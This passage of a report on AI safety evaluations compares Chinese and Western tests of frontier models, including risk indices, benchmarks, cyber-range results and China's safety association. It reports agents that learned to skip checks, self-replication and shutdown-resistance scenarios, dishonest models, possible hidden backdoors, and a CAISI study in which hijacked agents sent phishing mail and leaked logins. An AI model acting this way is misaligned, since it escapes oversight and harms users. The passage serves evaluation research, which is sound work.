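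Some agents change themselves as they work by storing memories and building their own tools, and they can pick up bad habits this way. For example, an agent might record that a task finishes faster if it skips the checks, and then skip them every time. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. They also observed agents running on OpenClaw as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and cautiously concluded that these interactions may not make the agents less safe.

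In the new self-replication scenario, an agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. This is closer to the loss-of-control cases that worry Western researchers than a plain instruction to copy files would be.

The overview table in version 1.5 lacks the column for zones that the first report had, so it is harder to see at a glance whether the newer models have moved from green to yellow.

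### Test software from Britain, benchmarks from America

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI agents, gives a model tools and access to files, lets it work through a task in many steps, and logs what it does. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) used Inspect to run two tests of general ability. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 practical tasks such as finding information on the web and processing files, and the second was a set of programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Each task ran in its own isolated container so that one run couldn't affect another.

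The laboratory also used Inspect's basic agent and matched its GAIA set-up to one from Princeton University. It allowed each agent 75 messages per task and counted a GAIA task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed in at least one of five about 67 percent of the time, so a foreign team that allowed only one attempt would get a far lower score from the same model with the same software.

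The laboratory used OpenCompass, an open-source platform from its own OpenMMLab team, to test coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. But many of the questions were American, including HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, and mathematics problems from a US high-school competition.

Chinese test software is available to foreigners in the same way. Besides OpenCompass, the laboratory has released DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 safety datasets, including benchmarks from its frontier risk work. A British team could use it to repeat some of the Chinese tests on a new model without contacting the laboratory.

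This sort of exchange has limits. A Chinese laboratory can use Inspect without UK AISI knowing and without committing to British thresholds or conclusions. If the two got different results for the same model, they would need some contact to compare settings and logs and find out why.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models across releases. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off outside tests don't show trends.

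The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores models for capability and safety, and its Risk Index tracks the risk in each domain. A model is riskier if it is more capable and has weaker safeguards. Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, if model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, B scores 70 and 50, and C scores 65 and 70, then C is not on the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. A and B are both on it, because A is more capable but B is less safe. Most of the models on the actual frontier were reasoning models, which were far more capable than the others but about as safe.

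In the year before the first report, the highest index rose 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This is the highest index any model has reached so far, so it cannot fall even if newer models are less risky.

The results for individual developers are more useful, and they show no clear split by country. Risk stayed low in every domain for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, risk in the three misuse domains rose early and then fell. The sharpest increases Concordia AI highlighted were in loss-of-control risk for Grok, from the American company xAI, and in biological risk for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent.

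Safeguards varied widely:

| Benchmark | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongREJECT, 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
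| MASK, honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Forty percent of models have strong safeguards on the biology test SciKnowEval, from China's Zhejiang University, but only 15 percent do on SOSBench, the other biology test. The results of any index that combines such tests depend heavily on which ones its makers choose.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and customers and regulators want them to. Developers find it harder to make a model honest about itself. In the first report, Concordia AI treated honesty as a proxy and early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.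 But honesty is only part of the problem, since an honest model could still take unauthorised actions.

Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In the first report, the largest rise over a year had been 50 percent. Models improved quickly in 2026, so much of the new increase may be real, but any changes to the tests or scoring in version 2.0 could also have added to it. Testing the 2025 models again under version 2.0 would separate the two effects.

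### How a score can move when the model doesn't

Shanghai AI Lab's capability score, which is separate from Concordia AI's index, is a good example of how much the scoring method matters. For each benchmark, the laboratory gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1 and places the others in between:

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

In July 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3 on GAIA. The lowest score was 4.9 and the highest was 61.2, so DeepSeek-R1 got

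(50.3 − 4.9) ÷ (61.2 − 4.9) ≈ 0.81.

The laboratory averages these results separately for the general benchmarks and for those in a particular field, such as cybersecurity. The capability score is the mean of the two averages, so a model averaging 0.80 on the general benchmarks and 0.60 on the cybersecurity ones would score 0.70.

If the laboratory added a model that scored 90 on GAIA, DeepSeek-R1's result would drop from 0.81 to 0.53, even though DeepSeek-R1 had not changed. The method is fine for ranking models that the laboratory tests together, but it doesn't work for tracking one model over time unless the testers keep the lowest and highest scores fixed.

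### Comparing Chinese and American models

Both organisations gave Chinese and American models the same questions, which helps make the results comparable, but the settings can matter as much as the questions. Some models let the tester turn step-by-step reasoning on or off. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 76.7 percent with reasoning and 33.3 percent without it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent with it and 30 percent without. Qwen3 led by about 17 points when both models used reasoning, but would have led by about 47 if only Qwen3 had used it. Even the 17-point gap could be due to chance, because a score of 60 percent on 30 problems has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

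Shanghai AI Lab (2025) labels which results used reasoning, but it reports general capability results for Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning off, while DeepSeek-R1 always reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7 percent on the same problems, but these scores don't show which model is better when both use reasoning.

Access is a bigger problem because it differs by country. In version 1.5, four of the five American models were closed, and the fifth, Google's Gemma, was the smallest model in the study with a published size. Six of the eight Chinese models were open. In the first report, the laboratory reached closed models through the developers' paid online services and ran most open ones on its own machines. It also used online services for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama, probably because they were too big for its eight A100 chips. Those chips hold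 at most 640 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's 685 billion parameters take up 685 gigabytes at one byte each.

GPT and Claude were the only model families that consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks in Concordia AI's first report, and filters on their online services may have contributed to that. An outside tester can't always tell whether the model or a filter refused a question, while an open model on the tester's own machine has no such filters. The source of a refusal doesn't matter to an ordinary customer, but comparing how well American and Chinese developers train their models would mean testing them all without filters, which requires the developers' cooperation.

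The language of the questions could also affect the results. Two of the laboratory's cybersecurity question sets, SecBench and OpsEval, are in both Chinese and English, but most of the benchmarks in Concordia AI's first report are in English. Chinese developers have to satisfy officials who test chatbots mostly in Chinese, so their models may refuse more reliably in Chinese than in English. Researchers could check this with a small test that asks each model the same 200 harmful questions in both languages.

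Some of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B all scored 98.2 percent. On GAIA, which tests models as agents, o4-mini scored 61.2 and QwQ-32B only 8.5. Tests of dangerous knowledge are becoming too easy to measure much further progress. In the year before Concordia AI's first report, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cyber attacks, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws.

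### Whether public tests measure real risk

Concordia AI's first results came from public benchmarks, so other researchers can check them, but developers may have trained on the same questions, by accident or on purpose. In its July 2025 hacking tests, Shanghai AI Lab gave agents unrestricted internet access. Many CyBench tasks come from past competitions whose entrants posted their solutions online, so an agent could have looked up an answer instead of working it out. This may not matter much to a defender, since real attackers search the web too, although real targets rarely have a published solution.

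The American company Gray Swan keeps its questions private to avoid this, but its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results by model and explains its methods, so it is more open than CAICT. One of its tests measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, however. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 25 percent against the first model and 69 percent against the second. Real attempts aren't independent, but any score based on one attempt probably understates what a persistent attacker can do.

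AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score of the frontier models on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, another American index. This somewhat supports the low scores Concordia AI gave Claude, but the support is weaker if the two indices share benchmarks. They may, because the Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP and MASK, both of which Concordia AI uses.

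For open-weight models, a test on the day of release can miss most of the risk. Concordia AI's first report found open and closed models about equally safe, except on biological risks, where open models did notably worse. Concordia AI's later *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that comparison, which is that anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. Even retraining for a harmless purpose, such as on customer service records, can weaken the safeguards. Suppose an open model refuses 85 percent of questions about weapons at release, and a week later someone posts a version that refuses 5 percent. An index based on the original would still show 85 percent.

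Tse and colleagues wrote the November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, as a companion to version 2.0 of the main framework. They keep the red and yellow lines but want developers of open models to act at lower levels of dangerous capability, because those developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. For instance, if a closed model needed extra safeguards once it could correct half of the errors in a set of laboratory protocols, an open model might need them once it could correct a third. They also consider how well society could withstand the harm. They acknowledge that retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

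The companion framework leaves out loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, but it says it will cover the risk if such evidence appears. This choice is questionable, since the framework also stresses that an open release cannot be reversed. If an open model copied itself or resisted shutdown, its developer could not switch off the copies that other people were running.

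Foreign researchers had a chance to influence this framework. Concordia AI held one workshop on it at a conference in Paris and another in Shanghai with the American nonprofit FAR.AI, and its acknowledgments list several outside readers who commented. The framework could also plausibly influence Chinese standards, because WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote version 1.5.

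## Western tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025, and UK AISI began publishing its own in July 2026. In the newest test, from December 2026, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was about as good at simulated cyber attacks as a closed American model from June. The institutes did most of this work without the developers' help, since anyone can download the models' weights. No Chinese developer is known to have given either institute access before a release.

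### What downloadable weights allow and what they hide

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the usual procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, which made a mistake in the setup unlikely.

A tester who has a model's weights can run the same model as often as necessary, and another team can check the results years later on an identical copy. With an online service, the company can replace the model at any time. Running the model locally also keeps the test questions from the developer, which matters for unpublished tests such as CAISI's PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

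Repeating a test of a Chinese model can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) prices one long attack on a simulated company network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. A university group could repeat the DeepSeek run ten times for about $12. Hosting the largest models is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than twice the memory of the eight chips Shanghai AI Lab used in 2025. Small groups will mostly have to rent access from a hosting company and trust it to run the right version.

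A tester who has the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals and test it without them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so it measured how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. CAISI calls this a lower bound, since an attacker could edit the weights.

Evaluators can't tell from the weights what data the developer trained on, which filters it runs on its own chatbot, or what its unreleased models can do. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a test will miss a backdoor unless the questions happen to include the trigger. NIST includes backdoors in CAISI's mandate, but none of CAISI's 2026 assessments of Chinese models includes a test for one.

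### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek came out on 30 September 2025, after President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, directed the center to test leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance.

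The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. In December 2025, CAISI published these scores again alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A selection, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
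| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested *agent hijacking*, a form of prompt injection that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

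According to the security news site iHLS, CAISI also used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics to test how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did. This is to be expected, because China's rules on content security reward such answers.

The follow-up test on Kimi K2 Thinking revealed more because CAISI asked its questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Western tester who used only English would have missed most of the effect. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek results because CAISI had since expanded the question set.

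### How far behind the newest models are

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. They have stronger defences than the old ranges. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is four months older, and no open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest range, and Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model.

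UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older, and the higher from a long attack on a range. UK AISI gave the range result less weight because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tried special methods to improve their performance. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who simply tried again when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task.

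In between, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the institutes had to use a hosted copy, and its setup limited which tests they could run. They mainly used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They also used an older cyber range with 32 steps. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

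| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack a small, poorly defended network unaided. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the result is little guide to how reliably K3 could do this.

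Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, not 24. The difference is small compared with the American lead, but it is about a third of the apparent gap between GLM-5.2 and K3.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, so although CAISI could reasonably describe DeepSeek's models as easy to hijack in 2025, that isn't true of every Chinese model now.

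For DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. It combined nine benchmarks using *item response theory*, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

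10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

Under CAISI's method, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across all tasks, which is doubtful for a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in hacking.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this claim on one American model, GPT-5-mini, which cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Matching models by performance makes sense for a buyer, but a single comparison doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general.

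CAISI was more careful in 2026 and published its rule for choosing which American model to compare with V4 Pro. It excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

Most of the American models in these tests were also closed. DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower than gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the 2025 evaluation, on both cyber benchmarks in the first table, but higher on the other three. Someone choosing a model to run on their own server would care more about this comparison than the one with GPT-5.

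The benchmark results for V4 Pro are harder to judge. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with American models that were two months old, not eight. CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and that DeepSeek's report left out the tests on which V4 Pro did badly. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 percent on PortBench, and 46 percent to 63 percent on a set of abstract puzzles that is also largely secret. V4 Pro could have trained on public test questions, or it could be worse at the skills that PortBench and the puzzles test.

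CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag also depends on its weighting. It gave each of five subjects equal weight, although cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. V4 Pro did poorly on both, and CAISI had estimated its cyber score from part of the test. The lag is probably real, since V4 Pro also trailed in software engineering, which was better covered, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as eight months. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check, and they have the same problem with CAICT's closed question bank.

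When CAISI tested safeguards, it ran the American models with the filters used on their public services, but ran GLM-5.2 locally with no safeguards beyond its own training. CAISI says this is how the model would run if someone hosted it themselves, and warns that results could differ on Z.ai's own service, which it didn't test. This is the right way to test what an open release makes possible, but a poor way to compare how well Z.ai and OpenAI protect their customers.

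Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, audited Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with reasoning and a filter on, and on another company's servers with both off. The results differed so much that Agarwal considered single scores too unstable to base policy on. But because the host, reasoning setting and filter all changed at once, the audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter. The joint test of K3 is some evidence that filters would not have improved the Chinese models' scores much, because the hosted copy attempted attacks despite its safeguards. However, the assessment doesn't specify which filters that copy had.

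NIST's testing of Chinese models has a political purpose. Its announcement of the 2025 evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers were more cautious. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, they described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. CAISI's mandate also includes helping ensure American dominance of international standards, and it is becoming more closely tied to the White House. Reuters cites a report that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it.

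The measurements have held up better than the press releases, which readers have good reason to discount. CAISI's 2026 assessments include results that favour Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and they include no test of political narratives. UK AISI, which doesn't share CAISI's mandate, and the private testing company Irregular also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's report, adds that the model solved none of the company's longest attack scenarios.

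### How China and its developers have responded

China's public replies have mostly been about penalties and motives rather than test scores. Beijing promised to retaliate when Washington threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, according to Semafor. American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation. CAISI's capability tests don't settle whether it did. Moonshot denied the accusation, and an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security found it technically weak, partly because Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced K3 much.

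The Chinese journal *文化纵横* (2026) complained more generally that American hawks use talk of "security threats" to lobby for holding China back. The complaint appeared in a preface, not an official statement, to the journal's translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In that report, the think tank proposes that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. This would make testing worse, because three days would leave little time to check the setup, let alone ask the developer about an odd result. The assessment of K3 came out after seven days and covered only cyber attacks, and CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the release.

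No Chinese developer has publicly credited a change to a Western evaluation. Z.ai may have come closest. CAISI noted in July that Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai published scores for its successor, GLM-5.3, on two cyber benchmarks, including ExploitBench. CAISI's report may have prompted this, but Z.ai also had a commercial reason to advertise a model that had become much better at finding software flaws.

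### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners. SemiAnalysis mentions only security teams in China, and no foreign evaluator has reported taking part.

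Foreigners did use a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, early without knowing it. Z.ai had released it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and only later confirmed what it was. An evaluator could have tested it there, but wouldn't have known whose model it was or which release the results applied to.

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a test of open weights can go out of date. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and the right data could attempt something similar, so CAISI's July scores measure the model as released, not the most it could do with further training.

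When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material to limit the model's hacking ability while keeping its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the limits. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3.

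Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and UK AISI's test followed in December. Moonshot had said it aimed not to release open weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". UK AISI's result is consistent with that aim, since K3.1 Pro only matched a closed model from June, but the model was still a large step for open models. UK AISI can't check how much the filtering helped, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. An outside tester with access to both versions before release could have measured the difference on private tests and told Moonshot whether to filter more.

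The July test of K3 found that the model's safeguards let it help with attacks. Moonshot announced these limits three months later. The test could have influenced that decision, but Moonshot may have planned the filtering earlier.

Western testers may not always be able to download the weights of Chinese models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicts that China will let companies release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. If so, CAISI and UK AISI would need a Chinese developer's cooperation to test the models that worry them most.

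## China's AI safety association and the international network of safety institutes

CAISI and UK AISI belong to an international network whose members compare methods for evaluating advanced AI. The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch in November 2024, and China isn't one of them. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), an alliance of eight existing institutions, as its equivalent of a safety institute. CnAISDA has since brought Chinese and foreign evaluation experts together, but it doesn't test models itself.

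### The search for a Chinese counterpart

After Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes (AISIs) in late 2023, foreign evaluators who wanted to compare tests with China had no obvious body to contact. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest therefore searched open sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing similar work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, published their survey, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, in October 2024.

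They started with English-language writing on Chinese AI governance by Concordia AI, Sheehan and Angela Huyue Zhang, and noted the institutions it mentioned. They then searched in Mandarin on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", and for "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Finally, they ran the same searches on Chinese government websites.

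To qualify, an institution had to belong to the government or have close links to it. It also had to do at least one of the core jobs of the American and British institutes, which are technical research (including evaluations), standards and international cooperation. If this was only a small part of its work, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of it, such as several publications. They recommended five institutions, each for particular topics:

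- CAICT for evaluations
- Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation
- TC260 for standards
- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) for international cooperation, mainly because it convenes Chinese and foreign scientists

They advised against partnering with some institutions that have relevant expertise or power. Peng Cheng Lab has researched AI safety and helped train large models, but it has close links to the Chinese military. They considered the CAC an undesirable partner because of its role in censorship, although they thought it was the body most likely to block a dangerous model in China.

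The method favours institutions that publicise their work. None of the searches would have found a ministry unit that tested models but published nothing.

### Why China had no seat in San Francisco

The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Chinese representatives attended the summit but didn't sign. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes the members as technical organisations. China was not a member, but individual Chinese experts joined some sessions of the San Francisco meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

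DigiChina, a Stanford University project, concluded that China wasn't invited at least partly because it lacked an institute. That can't have been the whole reason, because the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, and Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that neither had an institute at the time. Kenya hadn't signed the Seoul statement either. The organisers could have made the same exception for China.

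Elmgren and Guest suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to found an institute because it doubted it would be invited to join the international network. It would have been embarrassing to copy a Western institution in order to join a Western-led group and then be turned away.

Domestic rivalry probably also caused delay. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local safety body in 2024, and both bodies seemed to want to become the national one. The Beijing body called itself "Beijing-AISI" and hosted UK AISI for a meeting in October. Elmgren and Guest thought similar competition might exist inside the party and government, but they gave no example, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the rivalry between the two cities.

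The idea of a network was circulating well before CnAISDA launched. In a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing body, showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that a network spared the government from choosing a winner among the competing institutions. They think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, while the scientists who had pushed for it were more worried about catastrophic risks.

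### Eight members and no laboratory of its own

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its members are BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Neither of the rival city bodies is a member, although Zeng takes part as a professor at the Institute of Automation.

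Four of the five institutions that IAPS had recommended are therefore represented, if Tsinghua's membership covers its governance institute. IAPS noted the overlap in August 2025 on the web page for its survey, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. TC260 is not represented, so CnAISDA can discuss test standards with foreigners but can't promise to change one. CnAISDA has informal links to the people who could, since Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai of WG9 both appear on its website.

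Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member. The institute, which is under the industry ministry, had done little international work on AI policy, and another part of it serves the military industry. They guessed that it might be there to provide administrative support or to represent the interests of AI development as well as safety.

The association named no director at its launch. Its most prominent figures are Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA to the world as China's counterpart to the other institutes, but Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website.

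Besides representing China abroad, CnAISDA advises the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas UK AISI started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its website was only in English. Several months later, the same three researchers reported no improvement in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but said an official from China's economic planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's support, which had been uncertain at the launch.

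In Paris, CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation. The association wanted the United Nations to be the central forum, with safety institutes sharing their methods and discussing common risks. It also wanted the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. That goal would be very hard to reconcile with releasing such a model's weights, yet Fu defended open-source AI as easier to inspect for problems in an article about the launch.

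The document's English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version calls only for early warning and doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters to evaluators because a threshold requires a measurement. Governments could agree to warn one another without one, but to set a threshold, the institutes would have to agree on what to measure and at what level, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete before its developer has to add safeguards.

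CnAISDA has been active mostly at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 it reissued the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing from the new version.

At the conference a year later, CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue on evaluation drew more than 70 people. Tsinghua University says they included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the international network. Yao presented his team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating frontier evaluations, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards. The university doesn't say whether anyone from the foreign safety institutes attended,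 and it reports no agreement.

### What the international network does

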